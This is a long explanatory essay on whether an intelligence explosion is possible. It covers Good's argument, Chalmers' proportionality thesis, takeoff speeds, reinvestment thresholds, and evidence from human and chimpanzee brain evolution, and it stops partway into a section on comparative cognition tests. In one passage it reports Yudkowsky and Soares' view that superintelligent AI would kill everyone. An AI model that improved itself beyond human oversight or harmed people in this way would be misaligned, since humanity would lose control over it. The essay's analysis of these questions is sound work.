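# Is an intelligence explosion possible, and what does the human break from other apes say about it?

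## What an intelligence explosion and a singularity would be

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace until machines far exceed human ability. The singularity, as most people loosely use the word, is the break in history that such a period would bring. Both would arise from recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next, with or without human involvement. The philosopher Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that leading AI companies increasingly talk of having each system do more of the work of building its successor.

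There are two reasons to take the idea seriously. The first is that humans and chimpanzees share a common ancestor and have similar brains, yet only humans built science and industry, so perhaps a small gain in ability can sometimes have enormous effects. The second is that AI systems have begun to do some of the work of building better ones.

### Good's argument and its missing step

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, sketched the process twice. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good guessed that the main difficulty would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but a "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical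 one, and science would develop explosively. By "explosive" Good meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which is more modest than some later definitions. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

The famous version is Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an essay that many later writers date to 1965. With the steps that Good left implicit filled in, it runs like this:

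1. People build a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design better machines than people can.
3. People designed this machine. It can therefore design one better than itself.
4. The successor is a better designer again, and the same reasoning applies to it, and to its successor.
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

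If the first four steps hold, they give an endless series of machines, each more intelligent than the last. This need not be an explosion, because the gains can shrink so quickly that their total stays small. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, identified the missing assumption and called it the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In his example of how the thesis could fail, a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is still more intelligent than its maker, but the infinitely many gains compound to only about 21% above the starting point. If every generation had instead gained 10%, intelligence would have passed 100 times its starting level at the 49th generation.

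The five steps also leave out time. Forty-nine generations would take about four years at one a month, but nearly five centuries at one a decade. Good's conclusion requires a better designer to make *faster* progress, so the gains must not shrink and the generations must not take too long. The premises establish only that a better designer makes some progress, which is not enough to justify the word "unquestionably."

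Chalmers thinks the thesis can survive in a weaker form. It would be enough for it to hold for perhaps a hundred steps in one type of system that people can build, rather than indefinitely in all possible systems. The argument also needs only some capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability (Chalmers's example), and a link between that capacity and whatever else we care about. That capacity doesn't have to be a single thing called intelligence. Whether the link exists is an open question in each case. Better programming ability might plausibly bring better science, but it is much less clear that it would bring wisdom.

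### The senses of "singularity"

The word "singularity" is older than Good's essay. In a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". By 2009 the word had at least nine meanings in the literature, according to *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009). Writers often confused these meanings, although they need not all come true at once.

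Ulam's phrase describes a break in history. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the essay that spread the term, describes the same kind of break and attributes it to the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge compared this change to the rise of human life on Earth. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) also includes a fundamental break in human history in the definition it argues against.

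Vinge, who wrote science fiction, also had a limit to prediction in mind. He reported that writers who tried to extrapolate carefully felt "an opaque wall across the future". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, explained this limit with chess in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007): to know where the computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at its level. But a spectator who can't predict the moves can still bet sensibly on who will win. Yudkowsky also points out a contradiction that popular accounts tend to miss. Enthusiasts who extrapolate smooth curves of technical progress to predict when particular inventions will arrive can't consistently claim that the future beyond smarter-than-human AI is unknowable.

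"Singularity" can also mean that a quantity in a model reaches infinity at a finite date. "Singular growth" is a clearer name for this, since it distinguishes the equation from the historical event. In a toy case from Chalmers, each machine needs two years, as it experiences time, to produce a successor that is 10% more intelligent and runs twice as fast. The first round takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never passes four, so infinitely many generations fit inside four years.

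Sandberg writes that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible, and Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes in it. People use such equations because a curve can fit part of a process very well and then stop fitting. Thorstad cites a well-known model from 1960 in which continued hyperbolic growth would have made the world's population infinite by 2026. The population did grow that way for a time, but then its growth slowed.

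The meaning of "intelligence explosion" has also drifted. Some authors reserve the term for infinite growth, and the most common model of an explosion in Thorstad's survey does head for infinity at a finite date. Muehlhauser (2012) requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. This weaker sense is more useful, because objecting to infinity is easy and settles very little. An AI that became a thousand times more capable than any person and then stopped improving would change the world about as much as infinite growth could.

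### Fast and discontinuous

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far above human level. People arguing about takeoff often confuse its speed with its smoothness. If a capability has doubled every month for years and keeps doubling for another year, it ends that year 4,096 times higher. That growth is extremely fast but smooth, because it could have been predicted from the earlier trend. A discontinuity is a jump far above what could have been predicted from the earlier trend, and it can be small in absolute terms. For example, if a capability grows by 1% a year for decades and then a new method delivers twenty years of progress overnight, that jump is a discontinuity, but the gain is only 22%.

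The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it occurs within minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it takes months or years. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book, as Thorstad reports it, the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months. After 17.9 months the system is a thousand times as intelligent as at the start, and the curve shoots up to infinity at month 18. The curve has no jump, but somebody living through the last few weeks might find the growth hard to distinguish from one.

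An apparent jump can also come from the choice of measure. Sandberg describes a scenario from Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from a very low start. People are bad at telling apart degrees of intelligence well below their own, so the machines seem stuck for a long time. Then they cross the narrow range between a dull human and a brilliant one, and seem to leap. A good enough test of the underlying ability would show steady progress throughout, but a count of the jobs machines could take over might stay near zero and then rise sharply.

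### Thresholds and the reinvestment factor

The count of jobs is an example of a threshold effect, a large change in outcome caused by a small change in an underlying quantity. The standard illustration is the nuclear pile, an early kind of reactor. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some escape from the pile, other atoms absorb some without splitting, and the rest split more nuclei. A smaller share escapes from a bigger pile. If material is added a little at a time, disturbances die away until the pile passes a certain size, after which they grow.

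Which of these happens depends on the reinvestment factor, k. In the pile, k is the average number of new fissions that one fission sets off. In AI research, it is how much further improvement one unit of improvement produces. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay says that an explosion requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size (k > 1).

If each unit of improvement produces k more, one initial unit leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on. The table shows how that total builds up.

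| Terms added | k = 0.9 | k = 0.99 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 15.9 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 39.5 | 1,164 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 63.4 | 137,796 |
| All of them | 10 | 100 | no limit |

At k = 0.9 the feedback is valuable, since it turns one unit into ten, but the total levels off there, while at k = 1.1 it grows without limit. After ten terms, though, the three columns don't look very different, so somebody with noisy data from the first few rounds could easily misjudge whether k is above or below 1. The total does rise steeply even before k reaches 1. It equals 1/(1 − k) in that range, so it goes from 10 to 100 as k goes from 0.9 to 0.99.

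Chalmers's series of 10%, 5% and 2.5% is a process with k = 0.5, if we count improvement in percentages. A machine that gets 10% better every generation has k = 1 when we count in percentages and k = 1.1 when we count in absolute amounts, because each 10% is 10% of something larger. So the claim that k is above 1 means little unless we know how improvement is measured. To use the pile as a model for AI, we also need to know the generation time, which is how long a round takes, because a process with k = 1.1 may be over in a second or last for centuries. The value of k could change over time, falling as researchers use up the easy improvements or rising as AI takes over more of the work.

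Turing (1950) compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor, and an idea put to that mind to a neutron entering the pile from outside. He thought most human minds are subcritical, giving back less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a small proportion are supercritical and may produce a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him "very definitely subcritical", and he asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. Von Neumann held a related view about machines that build machines. Below a critical size, he argued, an automaton can only make something simpler than itself, but above that size the process can "become explosive". *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes these passages from von Neumann at length.

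Turing and von Neumann knew that these ideas were only suggestive. Turing called his passage on the pile a recitation "tending to produce belief" and did not claim that it was a convincing argument. Von Neumann never precisely defined the complexity that was supposed to have a critical size. Minds could certainly have such a threshold, and it would explain why humans behave so differently from other apes. We need evidence to determine whether one exists and which side of it AI research is on now.

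### What "practically possible" asks

Physics is not a near obstacle to an intelligence explosion. The speed of light and the finite supply of energy rule out infinite intelligence, but Chalmers finds it unlikely that human brains are anywhere close to what physical law permits. Thorstad, who argues the opposing case, doesn't rest it on physical impossibility either. He objects that defenders show an intelligence explosion to be conceivable and then write as if they had shown it to be likely.

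Whether the process would keep going in practice depends on the hardware and time that research needs. New ideas need testing, often on large numbers of expensive chips. Factories take years to build, and even a very intelligent person or program has to wait for a training run to finish. Chalmers's version of the argument includes the proviso "absent defeaters", which sets aside wars, deliberate bans and lack of interest. In a footnote, Chalmers allows that a shortage of resources might count as a defeater, or might instead mean that the capacity to build the next machine was never there. Such shortages hardly matter to the philosophical argument, but they may be the main consideration in a forecast.

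Good's starting point is much less hypothetical than it was. As of late 2026, AI systems do expert-level work in many fields, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code.

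Two bodies of evidence bear on what happens next. The first is human history, which people use to make what we can call the human–chimpanzee argument: a small biological difference between humans and chimpanzees came with a vast difference in what they can do, so a modest improvement might also make AI suddenly much more capable. The second is the feedback loop in AI research, where we can study directly how much each improvement helps with the next. An argument from one could fail while an argument from the other held. The human leap might have come from something that can be gained only once, such as language, and AI could still improve itself with k well above 1. Or our ancestors might have crossed a threshold, but AI research could still stall for lack of chips.

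## The argument from humans and chimpanzees

People usually make the human–chimpanzee argument in a sentence or two, which hides how much it assumes. Written out in full, it runs like this:

1. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived only a few million years ago, and their brains still have nearly all the same parts.
2. The biological changes that separate a human brain from a chimpanzee brain are therefore small.
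3. The practical difference is enormous. People have been to the Moon, and chimpanzees make simple tools.
4. The changes in the brain caused the practical difference.
5. They could do so because of something about intelligence in general, rather than something peculiar to apes or to evolution.
6. AI has not yet passed the corresponding point.
7. So a small improvement to AI could at some point bring a sudden and very large gain in what it can do.

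Few people would dispute premises 1 and 3. Premise 2 is true by some measures, since the period after the split is only about 1% of the time that complex animals have been common. Most of the disagreement is about premises 4 to 6. It also matters whether the jump was in intelligence itself or only in its results. The critical summary in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes the jump as one "in returns, if not in intelligence itself". A good test of mental ability might have found only a modest difference between our ancestors and their relatives, even though the eventual results differed enormously.

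In *Surprised by Brains* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines two observers who have never seen an intelligent species arguing about the first humans. The sceptic notes that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with hominids (here, the human line since the split) and predicts that if hominids can trade ideas, chimpanzees will do it 95% as well. That prediction would have been badly wrong, so very similar systems can have very different abilities. But when a reader asked how this was more than a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed that it wasn't, and said that if it proved anything, the debate would have just ended. The human case shows that such a leap is possible, but how likely one is in AI depends on what caused ours, and defenders of the argument have given at least three different explanations.

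### A bigger brain

The simplest explanation for the human break from other apes is brain size. A human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and if that difference was enough to produce the break, more hardware might be enough to produce a similar one in AI. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out how quickly AI models grow by such factors. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion, roughly a thousandfold increase over GPT-2 in four years.

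This growth is also a problem for the size version. A thousandfold increase amounts to five fourfold increases in a row. GPT-4 was far better than GPT-2, but it would be strange to call it five human–chimpanzee leaps ahead. So not every fourfold increase brings such a leap. The increase would have to happen at the right point, and we would need to know what is special about that point.

Yudkowsky (2013) had already rejected the pure size version of the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He wrote that the difference in brain size "tells us very little", because most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are almost certainly in the brain's algorithms. Strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if scaling up the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, had been enough to produce a human, human evolution would probably have taken much less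 time. Within our own species, brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3, which accounts statistically for about 9% of the variation, and childhood nutrition or parasites may explain part of the link. Some people have brains 25% larger than others without being superintelligent, and John von Neumann's exceptional intelligence evidently didn't require a brain twice the normal size.

AI Impacts adds an economic objection. If adding hardware were a cheap way to get outsized gains, developers would already be doing it, so AI at any given level would be running on a great deal of hardware. A jump would then happen only if the opportunity to add more hardware appeared suddenly. Yudkowsky describes one way it could. In his scenario, researchers first have a design that can improve itself to some extent, and then a group excited by the early results runs it on a hundred thousand times as much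 computing power.

### A better design

The design version of the argument is that a small change in how a mind works can make it more capable in many domains at once. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that you can "move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy. Our distant ancestors practised none of these, so natural selection can't have fitted the brain to each of them separately. It favoured brains that were good at things like chipping hand axes and outwitting other people, and those brains turned out to be general enough to learn physics, chemistry and metallurgy too.

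There is reason to think the change was small. Suppose that gene variant B helps only individuals who carry variant A, and C helps only those who carry both. A has to become common before selection can do much for B, and B before C, however intense the selection is. Many independent adjustments can happen in a few hundred thousand generations, but a long sequence of changes that each depend on the one before is much harder to fit into that time. Yudkowsky thinks this is why a human brain looks like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain and not like a new organ.

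Nobody knows what the crucial adjustment was, if there was one. The believer in *Surprised by Brains* offers several guesses. Learning might have compounded during childhood, or slightly better abstraction might have let a mind search far fewer possibilities. Brains might have become able to control themselves. Adding one missing part might have made a new kind of ability possible, or several of these changes might have multiplied one another's effects.

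The design version works only if most of the leap came from changes in the individual brain and AI still lacks whatever gave humans their breadth. If language and shared knowledge produced most of the leap, each brain may have improved only modestly. In 2021 Yudkowsky called the generality of systems like GPT-3 "weirdly shallow", because they had memorized huge numbers of patterns without generalizing far beyond the domains they were trained on. That description is harder to defend for systems that have solved famous open problems in mathematics. There could still be a deeper design to find, but AI has gained a lot of breadth without a sudden leap like the human one.

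### A critical threshold

Yudkowsky and Soares now defend a less specific version. They take the gap between humans and chimpanzees as evidence that intelligence has at least one threshold effect, but they don't commit to what crossed it. They compare it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Fermi had calculated that it would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks, though the bricks in the 57th layer weren't special. Hominid brains could likewise have improved steadily and still crossed a point after which the consequences were completely different.

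The threshold might have been the ability to communicate, or a grasp of abstract concepts that made communication useful. It might also have been a combination of abilities that worked only once each was good enough, or something nobody has thought of. For AI, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that poor long-term memory and the inability to keep learning may be holding systems back, and that something may "click" when developers fix these problems. They say a model three or four times larger might be enough, but AI might also need a new architecture and a decade of research.

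This version could be right even if the other two are wrong, because it only needs *some* threshold to lie ahead of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the two most familiar candidates, language and science, may not act as thresholds for AI, which had some knowledge of both from the start. The remaining argument is hard to test, because if there could be a dozen different missing pieces, the lack of a leap so far can always mean that the right one is still missing. The argument is better as a reason to prepare early, which is how they use it, than as a forecast. They also say that their larger claim, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doesn't depend on thresholds, only on AI continuing to improve.

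### Whether better brains became harder to improve

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* also contains a separate argument that doesn't depend on a leap. If each further improvement in intelligence is much harder to make than the last, an AI that improves itself will soon run out of improvements it can make. Yudkowsky argues that there is no sign of such a steep rise in difficulty in hominid history.

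The simplest evidence is timing. On Yudkowsky's rough dates, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but only 1.8 million to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. He raises the objection that these are just three labels on the fossil record, and that the earlier stage might have contained ten times as much mental improvement. He replies that throat shapes, tools and campfires seem to have improved at a steady or slightly rising rate, but admits that this is hand-waving.

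The argument from the body's energy budget is more careful. It goes as follows:

1. A body can spend a unit of energy on its brain or on something else, such as its immune system. If one of these brought more surviving offspring per unit, selection would shift energy towards it until the returns were about equal.
2. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation improves its algorithms, so that it can do the same thinking with 19%.
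3. Selection can then favour a smaller brain that does the same work, or it can favour spending the saving, and perhaps more, on extra thinking.
4. If extra thinking brings little benefit, the brain should shrink.
5. Hominid algorithms improved, and hominid brains grew. Extra thinking must therefore have been well worth its cost.

When lighting becomes more efficient, people may spend more on it, because the same money now buys more light. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. But someone whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less.

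The benefit can run out in two ways. More intelligence may bring no further advantage, as for a hominid that already outwits every deer, or some part of the brain may scale so badly that savings elsewhere don't help. Yudkowsky illustrates the second with meals that each require a bun and a hot dog. Every bun takes one unit of labour, but the first hot dog takes one, the second takes two, and so on, so nine meals take 54 units. Even if buns took no labour, 54 units wouldn't be enough for ten meals, because ten hot dogs take 55. Since brains grew about fourfold, Yudkowsky concludes that hominids had not hit either limit, and that more neurons brought significantly more thinking, which brought significantly more offspring.

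A small calculation shows how much this rules out. Suppose a brain uses energy *e* and does *a* units of thinking per unit of energy, for a total of *ae*. Selection favors the *e* that maximizes the fitness gained from thinking minus the fitness lost by using the energy. The table shows what happens when better algorithms double *a*, if the fitness lost at each *e* stays the same.

| How the benefit depends on the amount of thinking | Energy the brain uses after efficiency doubles |
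|---|---|
| Grows with the square root | Doubles |
| Grows with the logarithm | Stays the same |
| Stops growing at a fixed amount | Halves |

With square-root returns, a hundred times as much thinking brings only ten times the benefit, yet the brain still grows. Its growth is therefore compatible with ordinary diminishing returns, but it counts against returns as poor as logarithmic ones, which Yudkowsky associates with a "fizzle" in which self-improvement quickly dies out. This evidence is weaker still if energy became easier to get, because cooking or better food could have made brains grow even if returns were logarithmic. Yudkowsky says we can infer very little about the curve's numerical shape from the growth of brains. That growth does refute one simple objection to an intelligence explosion, that each step up in intelligence always takes exponentially more hardware, because the human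 brain isn't a hundred times the size of its predecessors.

He also says that if returns did diminish sharply, the leading species would slow down and others would catch up. Chimpanzees should have reached a simple protolanguage while hominids were struggling to get from protolanguage to full syntax. He gives poison as an example of this pattern, since millions of species are poisonous and none has left all the rest far behind. I think the comparison is weaker than it looks.

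Humans did have close competitors in the Neanderthals, who died out and whose brains may have been larger than ours. In reply to *Surprised by Brains*, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that useful genes hardly ever cross between species. Chimpanzees could not copy what hominids had gained, so the hominid lead could persist whether or not returns were diminishing.

### From outside selection to self-improvement

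Natural selection improved hominid brains, but a cleverer *Homo erectus* did not redesign its own genes, so its intelligence did not improve the process that shaped its brain. If an AI worked on AI, becoming cleverer would make it better at designing further improvements. Yudkowsky calls this "folding in" the curve, meaning that each improvement is as difficult as before, but the mind being improved now supplies the effort.

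Suppose a mind starts with an intelligence of 10 on some scale, and each unit of design effort adds one point. If outside selection supplies one unit per round, the mind reaches 110 after 100 rounds. If the mind supplies the effort itself, at a tenth of its current intelligence per round, it also gains one point in the first round but reaches about 138,000 after 100 rounds. If intelligence grew only with the square root of accumulated effort, the same feedback would bring the mind to about 60, which is less than the 110 it reached through outside selection when each unit of effort added a full point.

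The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much design work it took to find a better brain. The energy budget shows only what hominids gained from having larger brains, so Yudkowsky has to rely mainly on the timing of the fossil record, which is weaker evidence. He adds that human minds are far from optimal, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and that there is no known reason for the difficulty of improvement to rise steeply just above the human level.

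From this Yudkowsky predicts a split between "bottleneck" and "breakthrough". A mind that can make only tiny improvements to itself, compared with what millions of years of selection achieved, will get stuck unless somebody helps it, while one that can make significant improvements will keep improving at an increasing rate. Some minds would make slow, steady progress in between, but he expects that range to be narrow and any mind in it to be moving towards breakthrough.

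He is much less sure where the split lies. Natural selection produced humans without foresight, so designing an intelligent mind can't in principle require great sophistication. But natural selection also searched through an enormous number of organisms, and mice would probably do no better than chance at redesigning mice. His median guess in 2013 was that an explosion would take much more than a program that optimizes other programs, but significantly less than a fast AI equivalent of von Neumann working on many problems in parallel. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research alongside people, which looks like the in-between condition. The prediction is about a mind without outside help, and people still supply much of the effort, so this doesn't refute it. But the split may be hard to see from within a field where humans and machines improve AI together.

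### Rising selection pressure

Fossil dates show how much time passed, but the inference depends on how much selection took place. The more hominids did with their brains, the more their competition with one another would have depended on who had the better brain. If selection on brains became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*, a short interval could contain a vast amount of selection, and each unit of selection could have improved brains far less than before. Yudkowsky accepts that selection on brains almost certainly intensified. He also cites molecular evidence that genetic change sped up a hundredfold after the start of farming, though he suspects that much of this change involved traits like the ability to digest milk and wheat.

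His reply uses a standard result from population genetics. If a mutation raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s*, its chance of spreading through the whole population is about 2*s*, and the spread takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. For a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations, or about 22,000 years at 25 years per generation. If the advantage is a hundred times smaller, the chance falls to 0.06% and the time rises to over two million years. So if the benefit of each improvement had shrunk very much, hominid brains would have nearly stopped evolving.

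This sets a minimum for the *reproductive* advantage of each mutation, which can stay high while the gain in ability shrinks. Yudkowsky allows for this in the case of runaway sexual selection. If everyone competes for the cleverest mate, being very slightly cleverer brings a disproportionately large reproductive advantage, but an AI working on a scientific problem gets no such disproportionate benefit. The formula also doesn't measure how often useful mutations occur. They could have become rarer while each one remained as valuable as before.

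Intense selection is a problem for the human–chimpanzee argument too. The more selection went into the human brain after the split, the less reason there is to call the resulting changes small, as premise 2 does. Yudkowsky recognizes that strong selection would suggest humans are vastly smarter than chimpanzees because a lot of optimization went into them at ordinary returns. It would then be a mistake to cite the same few million years as proof that a little optimization can have enormous effects.

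### Observing only our own history

Only an intelligent species can ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Perhaps intelligence almost never evolves, and there is nobody to notice on the planets where it didn't. In that case, the fact that it evolved here tells us very little about how easy it was.

Yudkowsky, drawing on work by Hanson and by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, explains the effect with lockpickers. Suppose that lock A takes 0 to 200 hours to open, lock B takes 0 to 20 hours, and every time in those ranges is equally likely. Only about one lockpicker in 2,000 will open both locks within a total of two hours. Those who do will have spent an average of 40 minutes on each lock, even though A is ten times harder. Someone who looked only at their times couldn't tell which lock was harder.

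The same reasoning applies to hard steps, which are evolutionary steps so improbable that most planets never complete them. On the rare planets that complete them all, the steps should be spread roughly evenly over the planet's history, however difficult each one is. With five hard steps in four billion years, the chance that any particular one took five million years or less is about 0.6%. The passage from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is therefore too short to be a likely hard step. For the roughly fifty million years that Yudkowsky allows between mouse-like intelligence and ours, the chance is about 6%. Much earlier steps, such as the first self-replicating life or the first complex cells, are better candidates.

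So this bias probably doesn't undermine what the last few million years suggest about returns, although Yudkowsky warns that the calculation simplifies a disputed subject. The calculation also doesn't remove a more ordinary bias. Hominids attract attention because their brains kept growing, and a lineage chosen for that reason will show few signs of diminishing returns. A fair survey would include all the lineages whose brains stopped growing early.

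### Why brains stopped growing

Brain growth eventually stopped in our own lineage too. If continued growth was evidence that the benefits of extra thinking outweighed the burdens of a larger brain, the end of growth suggests that at some point they no longer did. One explanation is that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Yudkowsky doubts that humans are right at that limit, because some people have larger heads than average and their mothers survived. But this doesn't settle the question, because head size varies. Selection would produce an average that left most births safe and some fatal, and death in childbirth was common before modern medicine. Yudkowsky also notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains, and concludes that there has been no strong selection for bigger brains in very recent evolution. Just as people with enough light might use cheaper bulbs to save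 money rather than brighten the room, he thinks it plausible that better algorithms have lately reduced the resources brains need instead of making them larger.

This could have happened because additional neurons stopped adding much intelligence, which would make it harder for an AI to improve by growing. Or additional intelligence may have stopped leading to more offspring, which would hardly matter to an AI. We can't tell from brain size which of these happened, because evolution responds only to how additional neurons affect the number of offspring.

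Shulman applies the same distinction to other animals in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. He reports that the claimed correlation between IQ and success at work is 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, about 0.4 for low-complexity jobs and about 0.2 for simple, repetitive manual work. The correlation would presumably be even lower for an animal that has no hands or spends its life grazing. If it were 0.1 for orcas and elephants, they would gain little from becoming more intelligent, even if it took only a few mutations. The fact that they haven't would then be weak evidence that intelligence is hard to improve.

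Reproductive success is thus an unreliable guide to intelligence in both directions. Paul Christiano similarly objects that evolution was never selecting for the practical usefulness that AI developers want. AI Impacts would find the human–chimpanzee argument more convincing if someone showed that individual humans are radically better than apes on particular measures of cognitive ability, and that evolution was at least indirectly selecting for those abilities.

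## How human and ape minds differ

The human–chimpanzee argument works only if the biological difference between the two species is small, which depends on what we measure. A chimpanzee's brain has nearly all the same parts as ours, but ours is much larger and uses far more energy.

| | Human | Chimpanzee | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 1,500 g | 400 g | 3.8 |
| Grey matter of the cerebral cortex | 512 cm³ | 134 cm³ | 3.8 |
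| Neurons in the whole brain | 86 billion | 28 billion | 3.1 |
| Energy the brain uses per day | 516 kcal | about 170 kcal | 3.1 |

The cortex volumes come from Donahue, Glasser and colleagues' *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates* (2018), which used brain scans of 60 people and 29 chimpanzees. The other figures come from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). Her group counted the human neurons but predicted the chimpanzee number from brain size. The chimpanzee energy figure is that predicted number multiplied by her average of 6 kcal a day per billion neurons.

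### A scaled-up primate brain

Biologists long treated the human brain as an exception, because it is about seven times as large as expected for a mammal with our body mass. Elephants and whales have bigger brains, so size alone couldn't explain why we are cleverer. Herculano-Houzel traces the puzzle to the assumption that brains of equal size contain equal numbers of neurons. Her group tested this by breaking brain tissue down into a liquid containing the cell nuclei and counting them.

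Larger rodent brains have larger neurons. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only about ten or eleven times as large. A 1.5 kg brain would have 12 billion neurons if it followed the rodent pattern, and about as many as ours if it followed the primate pattern. The human brain has a remarkable number of neurons, but no more than expected for a primate brain of its size, so in this sense it is a scaled-up primate brain.

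Our neurons don't use an unusual amount of energy either. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compared six species from mouse to human. The number of neurons varied 1,213-fold, but the glucose used per neuron varied only 1.4-fold. As the human brain evolved to be larger, each additional billion neurons needed about as much energy as the last.

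These results favour the view that quantity made the difference, but cell counts reveal little about how the cells are connected. Two computers with the same number of transistors can run very different programs. Researchers also disagree about whether the human brain has the same proportions as other primate brains. They disagree mostly about the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and self-control. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) reports that this region holds about 8% of cortical neurons in humans and other primates alike. Donahue and colleagues found that it takes up 21% of the cortex's grey matter in humans and 17% in chimpanzees, and that the share of white matter (the long-distance wiring) beneath it is 1.7 times as large in humans.

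Part of this disagreement is about where the prefrontal cortex ends. The 2016 study counted everything in front of a particular landmark inside the brain. When Donahue and colleagues applied the same rule to their own scans, the shares were 15% and 14%, so most of the difference in grey matter disappeared. They argue that the landmark misses much of the prefrontal cortex, especially in humans. Even on their figures, the human share of grey matter is only 1.2 times the chimpanzee share, whereas the whole cortex is nearly four times as large in humans.

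### Genes and the common ancestor

A few mutations may be enough to triple the number of neurons. The number depends largely on how many progenitor cells an embryo has and how long they keep dividing. If all these cells divided once more before producing neurons, the brain would have twice as many. In this simplified picture, fewer than two extra rounds of division would turn 28 billion neurons into 86 billion. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* (2021) attributes the human brain's size mainly to its fast fetal growth continuing into early infancy, which it traces to changes in the activity of a few regulatory genes.

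Researchers have proposed specific genetic causes. The gene ARHGAP11B, which humans have and chimpanzees lack, makes progenitor cells multiply more when researchers add it to the brains of mouse embryos. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* (2014) proposes that brains expanded in monkeys, apes and humans mainly because their genomes gained copies of a DNA sequence that codes for part of certain proteins. This work doesn't show how much of the difference in thinking comes from either genetic change.

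Even if only a few genes changed, the change in the mind could have been large. A programmer can triple the size of a neural network by editing one number, but the larger network still needs more chips and electricity, and the length of the edit doesn't show how much better it will perform. And probably more than a few genes changed. *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (Laland and Seed, 2021), a review of the field, reports hundreds of genes that recent selection favoured in humans and whose activity in the brain changed considerably. Genes involved in the connections between neurons also reach peak activity later in the human prefrontal cortex, about five years after birth, compared with several months in chimpanzees.

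The differences between living humans and chimpanzees also include changes in both lines since they split from a common ancestor about six to eight million years ago. Herculano-Houzel and Kaas (2011), in *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules*, suggest that the great apes may have evolved unusually large bodies. If so, the human brain looks large for its body partly because we compare ourselves with apes whose bodies grew. But according to Laland and Seed, most of the known differences between human and chimpanzee brains arose in the human line.

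Herculano-Houzel estimates from fossil skull volumes that *Australopithecus* and its close relatives had 27 to 35 billion neurons, about the same as her prediction for a chimpanzee. She puts *Homo erectus* at about 62 billion and Neanderthals within the modern range. The number of neurons had roughly doubled by the time of *Homo erectus*, long before anyone farmed or wrote. If only the number of neurons mattered, the last two-fifths of the increase to the modern human number must have had far greater practical effects than the first three-fifths. A threshold could explain that difference, but so could something other than the number of neurons.

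### The same tests for children and apes

Anatomy can't show which mental abilities changed, so Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007). The chimpanzees were 3 to 21 years old and lived in African sanctuaries, and the orangutans were 3 to 10 and lived in a care centre in Indonesia. None of the participants had seen the tests before.

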